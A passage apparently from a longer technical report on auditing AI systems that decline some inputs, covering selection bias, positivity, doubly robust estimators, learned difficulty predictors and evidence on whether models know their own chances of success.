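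Survey statisticians use an identity of this form. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) attributes it to Xiao-Li Meng, who used it in 2018 to calculate how far the average of a self-selected sample is from the population average. Meng uses the term *data defect correlation* for the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. Case-mix adjustment replaces the quantity of interest with the part of it that the predictor misses.

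A tiny correlation can matter when coverage is low. *Six Statistical Senses* gives a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in survey data from the 2016 US election. If voters were evenly split and a survey reached 1% of them, a correlation of that size would move its result by 0.005 × 0.5 × √99, or about 2.5 percentage points. In an audit, the square root is 3 at 10% coverage and 1/3 at 90%, so with the same correlation and predictor, the excess left is nine times as large for a system that attempts 10% of its inputs as for one that attempts 90%.

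The formula depends on coverage but not on the number of inputs. Auditing ten times as many inputs makes the estimate more precise without reducing residual selection, so more data can make us more confident in a biased estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

An auditor who can guess what a system might select on can train the predictor to account for it. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and others about predictors whose errors average roughly zero on the full data and under every set of weights in a chosen class. On a new selection of inputs, such a predictor estimates the average outcome about as well as the best reweighting of the original data with weights from that class. An auditor could list plausible selection rules, such as attempting only short requests or only requests that mention an invoice number, and train the predictor until its average error is close to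 zero under each of them. The guarantee covers only these rules, so if the system uses a cue that none of them captures, the covariance can be as large as before.

### Inputs that the system never attempts

The auditor can compute the adjusted excess without knowing how the selecting system would have done on the inputs it declined, because the comparison covers only attempted inputs. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. To estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it, researchers need comparable people who didn't receive it, but they don't need every kind of person to have had a chance of receiving it.

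Estimating the full-workload score also requires *positivity*, which means that every kind of input has some chance of an attempt. Choe and colleagues state this as a minimum probability, ε. The system that attempts only the 500 easy billing requests violates this condition. If it succeeds on 450 of them, its full-workload score could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how it would do on the hard ones. More results on easy requests won't narrow that range, so statisticians call the score *unidentified*.

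Many selecting systems violate positivity by design. A common rule is to decline whenever the system's confidence is below a fixed threshold, so an input below the threshold has no chance of being attempted. As an example, Choe and colleagues cite a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. If a safety score counts only the time when the software is in control, such crashes won't appear in it.

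When a patient had no chance of receiving a treatment, it can be hard to say what "the result if they had received it" means. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this difficulty as philosophical. It is less serious for AI systems, because a developer can often switch off the option to decline and run the same system on the same input. Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require a similar version for evaluators, one that answers at least a small agreed share of the inputs it would otherwise decline. An auditor who can order forced attempts on randomly drawn inputs gets the same benefit.

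Recording more about each input makes positivity harder to satisfy, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. More detail makes it more plausible that the auditor has recorded everything the system used, but it also makes the system's decisions easier to predict. If the auditor can predict them with certainty, attempted and declined inputs no longer overlap. Many weak clues together can predict a decision almost perfectly. If each clue predicts the decision correctly 55% of the time, and the clues are independent, a majority vote of about a hundred of them is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of about a thousand is right 99.9% of the time. The text of a request can easily contain that many weak clues, although in real text many of them would share information.

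D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the chance of an attempt stays between η and 1 − η for every input, no matter how many features the auditor records. Then, unless the features are strongly correlated with one another, the average difference between attempted and declined inputs must shrink towards zero on most features as the number of features grows. A system that declines inputs because they differ from those it attempts is unlikely to meet this condition.

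They also prove that, under the same assumption, no model can predict the decisions correctly more than a share 1 − η of the time, which gives the auditor a simple check. Suppose a model trained on the saved text predicts whether the system will attempt new inputs with 98% accuracy. The chances of an attempt then can't all lie between 3% and 97%. A related result implies that at most (1 − 0.98) ÷ 0.1, or 20%, of inputs can have a chance between 10% and 90%. If the system attempts half of the workload, at least a quarter of all inputs must have less than a 10% chance of an attempt. One standard response is *trimming*, or dropping the inputs whose chances are too extreme. With cutoffs of 10% and 90%, trimming would remove at least 80% of the workload, and the result would describe only the remaining inputs.

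The auditor has a better option if most of the detail in an input is irrelevant to success. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap on the full input is unnecessary when some summary of it contains everything relevant to the outcome. The auditor then needs attempts only at every value of the summary, which statisticians call a *prognostic score*. Suppose a system never attempts requests that mention a refund, but refund requests are no harder or easier than others. Comparing requests by their full text fails because the auditor has no attempted refund requests to learn from. The auditor can instead compare requests by difficulty and use attempts at other requests that are equally hard.

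Predicted difficulty is meant to be such a summary, but a score based on other systems' results can miss what this system is good or bad at, as with the Portuguese specialist. And if the system attempts only the easy requests, the difficulty score determines which ones it attempts, so there are no attempted hard requests to compare with the skipped ones.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, apply the same idea to text. They ask, for example, whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. An email's text determines whether it is polite, so a polite email and a rude one can never have the same text. Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict the outcome for each email, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude. They then compare emails using only those two predictions, which drops the details that reveal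 politeness but don't affect the reply. Confidence intervals based on the outcome predictions alone almost never contained the true effect, so they combined the predictions with an estimate of the chance that each email was polite.

### The doubly robust estimator

Choe and colleagues use the same kind of combination to estimate full-workload scores. For a workload of n inputs, the formula is

full-workload score ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ [ mᵢ + (Aᵢ ÷ gᵢ) × (yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

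In this formula, mᵢ is the predicted chance that the selecting system itself succeeds on input i, gᵢ is the estimated chance that it attempts the input, Aᵢ is its actual decision and yᵢ is its result. The sum covers all inputs, including those the system declined.

The first term, mᵢ, is the predicted score for each input. Its average over the whole workload will be wrong if the predictor is wrong, so the second term corrects it. For a declined input, Aᵢ is 0, so the second term is 0. For an attempted input, yᵢ − mᵢ is the predictor's error, and dividing by gᵢ reweights that error so that it also counts for similar inputs the system declined.

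In the earlier reweighting example, an ordinary system succeeded on 405 of the 450 easy requests it attempted and 75 of the 150 hard ones. Suppose the auditor has a bad predictor that gives 0.8 for every request, but the auditor knows the correct chances of an attempt, 0.9 for easy requests and 0.3 for hard ones. The first term averages 0.8. The system had 45 more successes on easy requests than predicted (405 against 360), so the correction for those is +45 ÷ 0.9 = +50. It had 45 fewer on hard requests (75 against 120), so the correction for those is −45 ÷ 0.3 = −150. The total correction is −100 over 1,000 requests, or −0.1 per request, which gives the correct estimate of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

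Suppose the predictor is right but the auditor wrongly believes that every request has a 0.6 chance of an attempt. The first term averages 0.7, the errors cancel within each group, and the estimate is again correct. Statisticians call the estimator *doubly robust* because only one of the two models has to be right. If both are wrong, with 0.8 for every prediction and 0.6 for every chance of an attempt, the estimate is 0.8, which is 10 points too high.

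Choe and colleagues show that the bias is the average of the error in g times the error in m, divided by g. Two moderate errors therefore multiply into a smaller one. Positivity still matters because dividing by a very small g, the chance of an attempt, can turn a small product into a large bias.

Estimating g can itself introduce error. According to *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (2023), neural networks tend to be overconfident when estimating such probabilities. If the true chance of an attempt is 10% and the model estimates 2%, each attempted input counts 50 times instead of 10. The paper recommends calibrating these estimates, for the same reason that an auditor calibrates the difficulty predictor, and warns that trimming extreme weights can itself introduce bias.

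Choe and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data where they knew the right answer. They scattered 2,000 points over a square, labelled them by which side of a diagonal line they fell on, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. Classifier A used the correct line, and classifier B used a curve that put some points on the wrong side. Each classifier declined 80% of the points near its own boundary and 20% of the others.

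| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-workload score | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Selective score | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Coverage | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Classifier A gained nothing by declining, because its only errors came from flipped labels, which were spread evenly over the square. Classifier B's errors were concentrated near its boundary, so declining there kept many of them out of its score. The gap between the two classifiers' selective scores was less than half the true gap.

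The researchers then repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time calculating a 95% confidence interval for the gap in full-workload scores. A valid interval should miss the true gap about 5% of the time. With linear models for both m and g, the doubly robust interval missed it every time. A linear model can't represent the chance of declining, which is high in a band around the boundary and low on either side, and the linear model of success failed for a similar reason. With random forests, the interval missed the true gap 5% of the time.

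Flexible models didn't produce valid intervals without the correction term. When the researchers only averaged the predictions from random forests, their intervals missed the true gap 64% of the time. With a more elaborate combination of several models, they missed it 91% of the time. An auditor who trains a large model on raw inputs and simply averages its output over the full workload risks the same problem. Reweighting without predictions missed 14% of the time with random forests and 3% with the combined models, but in the second case its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. The doubly robust intervals stayed valid as long as every point had at least a 20% chance of an attempt, and missed too often below that. Choe and colleagues expect this threshold to vary from one problem to another.

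They also ran three comparisons on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 5,000 images and a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The first compared a classifier with itself at two confidence thresholds. The stricter version had a selective score 0.06 higher and coverage 20 points lower, but the true gap in full-workload scores was zero, and the interval, from −0.005 to 0.018, included it. This success was partly luck, because fixed thresholds violate positivity. The two versions declined similar images and would have scored similarly on them. The second comparison also used one classifier with two rules for declining, but added some randomness so that positivity held. The interval, from −0.014 to 0.008, was again consistent with no gap. The third compared classifiers whose true gap was −0.029. The interval, from −0.051 to −0.028, excluded zero and contained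 the true gap just inside its upper end.

These experiments gave the auditor an important advantage, because its models of success and of declining used exactly the same image features as the classifiers, extracted by a neural network called VGG-16. In the first two comparisons, the classifier was a single layer on top of those features, and its confidence determined what it declined. The auditor's models were also single layers on those features, so they had direct access to the information behind every decision. Choe and colleagues did not test an auditor with a weaker image model, whose features might omit information the classifier used to decide what to decline.

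## How well can difficulty be read from raw inputs, and does this beat hand-coded covariates?

A model trained on raw inputs can explain much more than hand-coded covariates do, but the gain varies a lot. It was large for knee X-rays. For text it ranges from useful to almost nothing, and it tends to shrink when new inputs differ from the training data.

### Pain and knee X-rays

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade from a radiologist. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that their knee damage is worse in ways the grade doesn't capture. In 2021, researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict pain from the X-ray alone.

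The researchers used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Patients had X-rays at up to five visits, and their answers to questions about pain gave each knee a score on a 100-point scale. Radiologists graded each knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. The researchers built the network with data from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295, whose data they didn't analyse until the model was final.

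They then fitted a regression that predicts pain from a severity score and the patient's group. The weight on the group is the gap in pain that remains between patients with equal severity scores. The table shows this gap, in points on the pain scale, between Black patients and everyone else, between patients earning under $50,000 and those earning more, and between patients without a college degree and graduates.

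| Adjusted for | Race | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounts for 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's prediction accounts for 43% (33% to 56%).

The network wasn't especially good at predicting pain, with an R squared of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for the grade. It explained about 60% more of the variation in pain than the grade did, but nearly five times as much of the racial gap. As with the billing requests, overall accuracy did not reliably indicate how much of a particular gap the adjustment would remove.

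The network removed more of the racial and income gaps than even more detailed hand-coded records did. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan for damage to cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow. In this subset, adjusting for ten variables drawn from those scores removed only 2% of the racial gap and 32% of the income gap. The network removed 52% of each using only the X-rays.

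Hand-coded features helped to train the network. Besides pain, it had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they look for, which steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Once trained, it needed only the X-ray.

The network could have shrunk the racial gap without measuring severity, by recognising race from an X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients simply because they report more on average. That would be a form of over-adjustment. To check for this, the researchers controlled for race, income and education. A one-point difference in the network's prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before controlling for them, and a 0.83-point difference after. A network that had only learned to recognise these groups would have had almost no predictive power left. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each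 racial, income and education group.

To test whether the network gained only from having finer scores than a five-level grade, the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels, with the same number of knees in each as the radiologists' grades. This coarse version still removed 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and it agreed with the grade on only 49% of knees. The network also used information beyond what radiologists already record, though the researchers couldn't work out which features of the knee it came from. The grade and the 18 other features together explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but the predictions were linked just as strongly with pain after the researchers accounted for all of them.

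A coarse grade left most of a gap unexplained, and a model given the whole input explained much more of it, which is encouraging for an auditor. But no one in this study chose knees to improve a score, so we can't tell from the 43% how much of a selecting system's excess a similar network would remove.

We also can't know whether 43% is the right answer for knees, because the remaining gap could come from stress, damage the network failed to detect, or both. In the billing example, however, the right answer is known, since a correct adjustment would remove an ordinary system's whole excess. An auditor can test a predictor on cases like that.

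### Predicting whether an AI system will succeed

Most of the inputs in an AI audit will probably be text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* compares three ways to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. It uses results from 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The models' accuracy ranges from 10% for an early OpenAI model to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

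One predictor uses scales that people designed for 18 demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or dealing with an unusual problem. A language model reads the question and scores each demand from 0 to 5 or above, following a rubric with three example questions for each level. A 19th number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions. A random forest then predicts success from these 19 numbers.

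The other two predictors work directly from the text. One averages standard word embeddings (GloVe) and gives the result to a random forest. The other is the language model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the question.

The researchers tested all three on questions from the same tasks as the training data, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the *calibration error*, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate among questions with similar predictions. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

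| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separates successes from failures as well as the demand scores do, but its probabilities are less accurate. On new benchmarks, it does worse on both measures. Fine-tuning also took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each of the 15 models, while the random forest that uses demand scores took four seconds to train on a laptop chip, not counting the time needed to give the questions their demand scores.

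This result supports hand-coded covariates only in part, because the demand scores are very different from a label such as "billing question". People chose what to score, and a language model read each whole question to assign the scores. It suggests that an auditor can get much of the benefit of raw inputs from well-designed features, as long as a capable reader fills them in from the full input. The researchers report that six of the features predict success about as well as all 19.

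An auditor's expected score, averaged over a full workload, can be wrong by at most the calibration error. On new benchmarks, that limit is about 4 percentage points with the demand scores and about 12 with the fine-tuned model. The error can exceed the limit on the inputs a system chooses to attempt, as it did in the billing example.

The word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o their AUC was 0.40, so they ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 60% of the time. Adjusting with a predictor like that can be worse than using the category average. The earlier predictor sorted 80% of requests correctly and gave probabilities of 0.82 and 0.58 to its "easy" and "hard" piles. Suppose it sorts only 40% correctly on 1,000 billing requests of a new kind. An ordinary system attempts the 500 easy ones, and the predictor puts just 200 of those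 in its easy pile. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.58, or 67.6%, which is below the category average of 70%. The adjustment therefore increases the system's excess from 20 points to 22.4.

How much the predictions worsen also depends on the AI system. With demand scores, the AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before it answers, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.70. The researchers attribute part of the drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They also note that the demands of some benchmarks barely overlap with those of the others, so a predictor trained without those benchmarks has had little similar training data.

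The study was later published in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate for that model. An accuracy of 88% is a clear improvement on that, but a smaller one than it may seem.

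### Differences between categories and within them

Even the high AUC values on familiar tasks may overstate how useful these predictors would be in an audit. The 20 benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a predictor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. If a model succeeds on 90% of one benchmark and 50% of another of the same size, recognising the benchmark is enough for an AUC of 0.74, as with the easy and hard billing requests. An auditor who records the topic of each request already has that information. To improve case-mix adjustment, a predictor has to capture differences in difficulty within a topic, and a pooled AUC doesn't show how much of the predictor's power comes from those differences.

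Results from a single benchmark are weaker, though closer to what the auditor needs. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained predictors on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to engineering, using the results of 41 language models. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 12 predictors for each model and 492 in all. Most were only slightly better or worse than chance, and the best reached an AUC of about 0.7. They also fine-tuned small language models to predict success, but these did no better.

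A second measure, Winkler's score, rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct ranking. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the model's average success rate, as a category average does. The best predictors scored about 0.15, and many scored below 0, which means an auditor who used them would get less accurate probabilities than from the average alone.

These predictors were simpler than the ones that use demand scores, so the choice of benchmark may not explain the whole difference. The results also depend on the AI system. For models that did badly on MMLU-Pro, no predictor got a better Winkler's score than always predicting the average success rate, and the richest representation of the text did worst, because the predictors fitted noise in the training data. For models that did well, the richest representation did best. A more detailed representation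 therefore helps when a system's failures follow a pattern, but can make predictions worse when they don't.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst mistakes of one of their best predictors, trained on GPT-4o's results. When it confidently predicted success but GPT-4o failed, the questions were mostly short and many looked simple. When it predicted failure but GPT-4o succeeded, the questions were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The researchers attribute the mistakes to GPT-4o's own unpredictability and regard the predictor's estimates as reasonable. The pattern should still concern an auditor, because if the predictor treats length as a sign of difficulty, a system that is good at spotting long but easy questions will get credit for solving hard ones.

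The same predictors did worse, especially in calibration, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks they had not been trained on. The predictors that did best on MMLU-Pro were often not the best on the new questions. So an auditor can't assume that the predictor that does best on familiar inputs will still be the best choice when the workload changes.

### Predicting what people find hard

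The evidence is less encouraging if the auditor defines difficulty by how well people do. Exam boards have tried for decades to predict the difficulty of new questions from their text, because testing each question on students is slow and risks leaking it. *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition to do this for 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam. More than 300 medical students had answered each question, and the difficulty label was based on the proportion who got it right. Teams trained their models on 466 questions and tested them on the other 201.

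Seventeen teams took part, with up to three entries each. The best entry had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.299. Guessing the same difficulty every time gave an error of 0.311, which would have ranked 16th. Based on the squared errors, the best entry explained about 8% of the variation in difficulty.

Chance can't explain much of the remaining 92%. The proportion of correct answers among 300 students varies by only about 3 percentage points through chance, much less than the result of a single billing request does. Most of the variation in these labels was therefore real, and the entries failed to predict it.

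That would give the adjustment almost no effect in the billing example. If a system attempts exactly the easy half and the predictor is calibrated, the adjustment removes a share of the excess equal to the share of the variation in true difficulty that the predictor explains. With a predictor that explains 8%, the adjustment would remove about 1.5 of the 20 points.

More data might have helped, but probably not much. Yaneva and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to predict difficulty for 12,038 questions from the same exam, using 113 hand-coded language features combined with embeddings. Its error was 0.225, against 0.237 for a constant guess, so it explained about 10% of the variation. The competition's winner used a modified language model trained to predict difficulty and response time together. Entries that combined hand-coded language features with embeddings did worse on difficulty,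 but the 15 best entries all had errors between 0.299 and 0.311, so the learned models' advantage was tiny in absolute terms.

The way the exam is written may be part of the reason. Its guidelines tell question writers to leave out irrelevant or misleading details, and not to make the correct answer longer or more specific than the others. These rules remove many of the clues a predictor could otherwise use. The questions then test mostly medical knowledge, so their difficulty depends on what students happen to have learned. Some questions also had an image, such as an X-ray, that the teams didn't receive. Vocabulary and sentence structure were more useful for predicting difficulty in language tests, where they are part of what the test measures.

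Response time was much easier to predict than difficulty for the same medical questions. The best entry, a BERT language model with no special modifications, had a typical error of 23.9 seconds, against 31.7 for a constant guess, so it explained about 43% of the variation. The text evidently contained plenty of information about how long a question would take, but little about whether students would get it right.

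Some teams also had language models answer the questions and used the responses to help predict difficulty, since a question that is hard for a language model may also be hard for a student. One of these entries came second, with an error of 0.303. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compares more than 20 language models and finds that larger ones are not reliably better at judging what people find difficult. Models that answer the questions well are often worse at this judgment. An auditor who uses people as the reference therefore can't count on a newer, larger model to fix a poor predictor.

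### When to use a learned predictor

Learned predictors help most when the recorded covariates are coarse, the input contains a lot that nobody has recorded, and there are many labelled examples of the same kind. Knee X-rays met all three conditions. Licensing questions met the first two, but even thousands of examples didn't produce a good predictor, so an auditor needs to test the gain on each workload. The fairest comparison is within the categories the auditor already records. If the learned predictor's probabilities are no better there than the category average, it adds nothing to the adjustment.

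The training data also need to cover the kinds of input that a system might favour. When the knee researchers left all Black patients out of the training data, the network removed 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but more diverse samples. Similarly, if a selecting system prefers Portuguese requests but the reference systems attempted only English ones, the predictor has no data on which Portuguese requests are easy.

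A predictor can still work on data from a new source. In the knee study, researchers repeatedly trained the network on four of the five sites and tested it on the fifth. On average, the network removed 31% of the racial gap at the unseen site, while the grade removed 7%. But all five sites took the same kind of X-ray under one protocol, so this was a smaller change than moving from one benchmark to another.

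An auditor can run a similar test by leaving out one category of request at a time, training the predictor on the rest and checking it on the missing one. The results show roughly how well the predictor will do on a new kind of request. If it does badly, scores on designed scales, like those in *General Scales*, are probably a better temporary choice than a model fine-tuned on the text, because the scales lost less accuracy on new benchmarks. The reference systems can then attempt a sample of the new requests to provide labels for retraining the predictor.

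## Can an outside predictor match what the system knows about its own chances?

An outside model can often predict a system's successes about as accurately as the system itself can, but only after training on a full record of the system's results. Auditors usually don't have that record. Even with it, factual recall seems to be a partial exception, because the question alone doesn't show whether the system has memorised the answer.

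Some inputs are hard for every system of a given kind (*general difficulty*), and others are hard only for one of them (*system-specific difficulty*). A predictor trained on reference systems can learn only general difficulty. Suppose an auditor uses one system as the reference for another, and each answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 600 and both are wrong on 200, and each is right on 100 that the other gets wrong.

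If the first system can recognise only the 200 questions that both systems get wrong, it attempts the other 800 and gets 700 right, or 87.5%. The reference also gets 700 of those 800 right, so the adjusted excess is zero. If the first system can recognise every question it would get wrong, it attempts 700 and gets them all right. The reference gets 600 of those 700 right, or about 86%, so the adjusted excess is about 14 points, even though the two systems have the same score on the full workload.

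Real systems recognise their failures much less reliably than that. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any information about its own chances of answering correctly that another model couldn't get by reading the same question.

### Predicting from the question alone

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against such private information in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They recorded which questions two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then fine-tuned each model to predict, from the question alone, whether a named model would get it right. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and tested it on about 3,500 others. The table shows the AUC for each pairing of predictor and named model.

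| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor: Qwen2.5-72B | Predictor: Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are not very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly and always predicting "correct" would have done just as well. AUC is more informative, and by that measure Qwen is the better predictor in both rows. Which model makes the prediction therefore matters more than whether it is predicting itself.

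Models may still be slightly better at predicting their own successes than other models are. The two self-predictions have an average AUC of 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743, a gap of about 0.01. The same calculation on two pairs of smaller models in the paper gives gaps of 0.009 and 0.005. In one of those pairs, Qwen3-8B predicted the successes of Qwen2.5-7B better than Qwen2.5-7B predicted its own, with an AUC of 0.751 against 0.719. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

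The most striking results come from predictors that also read the system's answer. An auditor can't use these for case-mix adjustment, because declined inputs have no answers to read and a difficulty predictor shouldn't see the system's own work. Given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's successes with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama predicted its own, probably because Qwen has more of the relevant knowledge and can detect more of the errors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the records of eight systems reached 0.849 for Llama3-70B, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own confidence in its answers, but only the smaller model was trained to make these predictions.

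The question-only version of the eight-system predictor is more useful to an auditor. It predicted Llama-3.1-8B's successes with an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for a predictor trained only on that model's record. Other systems' results therefore helped predict this model's results, as expected if much of the difficulty is shared across systems.

But equal accuracy isn't enough for a valid adjustment. As in the billing example, a system that makes different mistakes from the predictor can keep much of its excess. Xiao and colleagues compare the accuracy of self-predictions and cross-predictions, but they don't compare whether the two go wrong on the same questions.

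### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied where self-predictions and outside predictions diverge. They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, or internal state. They tested three open models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. As each model read a question, they recorded its activations at the last token, before it had produced any answer, at every fifth layer.

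A *self-probe* predicts a model's success on a question from that model's own internal state. An *external probe* predicts the same model's success from the internal state of a different model given the same question. Both are trained on the first model's results, so they differ only in which model's internal state they use. The questions came from three datasets that test factual recall and two that test mathematics.

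On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's internal states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests Gemma represents questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models could hide a real difference between self-probes and external probes. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If an external probe can tell when the model it reads will succeed, its predictions will also be correct for the other model on about 80% of the factual questions, even if it contains no information specific to the other model. A self-probe that contains such information may therefore score no higher overall.

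The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Self-probes now did better than external probes for all three models on all three factual datasets, by statistically significant margins. In mathematics, external probes did as well or better.

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, measured as a share of the gap between the external probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1. In a version of the test that adds the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside source, the self-probes' lead in AUC is 0.015 to 0.034 across the three models when averaged over layers, and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer. Even at the best layer, the published numbers imply that the self-probes had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions. So when similar models disagree, a probe of a model's own internal state predicts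 whether it will be right only slightly better than chance.

Scoring only the disagreements also puts external probes at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an audit. If an external probe has picked up a signal specific to the model it reads, that signal points the wrong way on every question where the two models disagree. This effect accounts for part of the measured gap. The gap is still evidence that models have signals of their own, because the effect depends on such signals, but it overstates how much worse an external probe would do on an ordinary workload.

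A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and mathematics is that the model has to look facts up in memory. On factual questions, the self-probe has no advantage in the early layers. An advantage appears between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and grows from there, which would fit such a lookup. Whether the lookup succeeds depends on what the model happened to learn in training. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can read from the problem.

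Much of what predicts success on factual questions is also visible from outside the model. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their predictive power on the three factual datasets. The people, places and things in a question therefore account for a large part of whether a model gets it right. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same change left the probes no better than chance.

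An auditor should therefore expect more residual selection in a workload of factual lookups than in one of mathematical problems. The evidence comes mainly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the factual datasets contain short trivia-style questions. The researchers did not test coding or everyday reasoning.

### Systems trained to solve or delegate

None of the models in those experiments declined anything. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To create the training labels, they had the original model attempt each problem five times. They labelled a mathematical problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were. Reinforcement learning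 then rewarded the model when its decision matched the label.

Without this training, two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, delegated at most two of 722 programming problems, even though they solved fewer than 17% of the hard ones. After training on mathematics or science alone, they delegated between 58 and 124. The researchers also measured how the models would have done on the delegated problems, so every part of the full-workload identity is known.

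| System | Trained on | Coverage | Selective score | Score on declined problems | Full-workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | mathematics | 0.83 | 66.7% | 15.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | science | 0.87 | 63.0% | 12.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 0.92 | 71.7% | 20.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | science | 0.89 | 73.8% | 18.2% | 67.6% |

These systems scored 4 to 9 points higher when they chose what to attempt, in a field where they had no practice at choosing. An auditor would ask how much of this gain comes from general difficulty, which the auditor could estimate from other systems' results.

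Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing each system with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from a different laboratory. They had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and recorded its pass rate, the share of solutions that worked. They calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third. The correlation between a system's decisions and its own pass rate was 0.22 to 0.32 after accounting for OLMoE's pass rate, while the correlation between its decisions and OLMoE's pass rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 after accounting for its own. The decisions therefore follow the system's own strengths and weaknesses more closely than OLMoE's.

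They also built a rule that delegates the same number of problems as each system, choosing the ones with the lowest OLMoE pass rates. They scored both with macro F1, which is 1 if every decision is right and gives the "solve" and "delegate" classes equal weight. The systems scored 0.57 to 0.64 and the rule scored 0.52 to 0.58, with each system ahead by 0.05 or 0.06. The systems had only read the problems, while the rule used the results of 32 attempts at each one.

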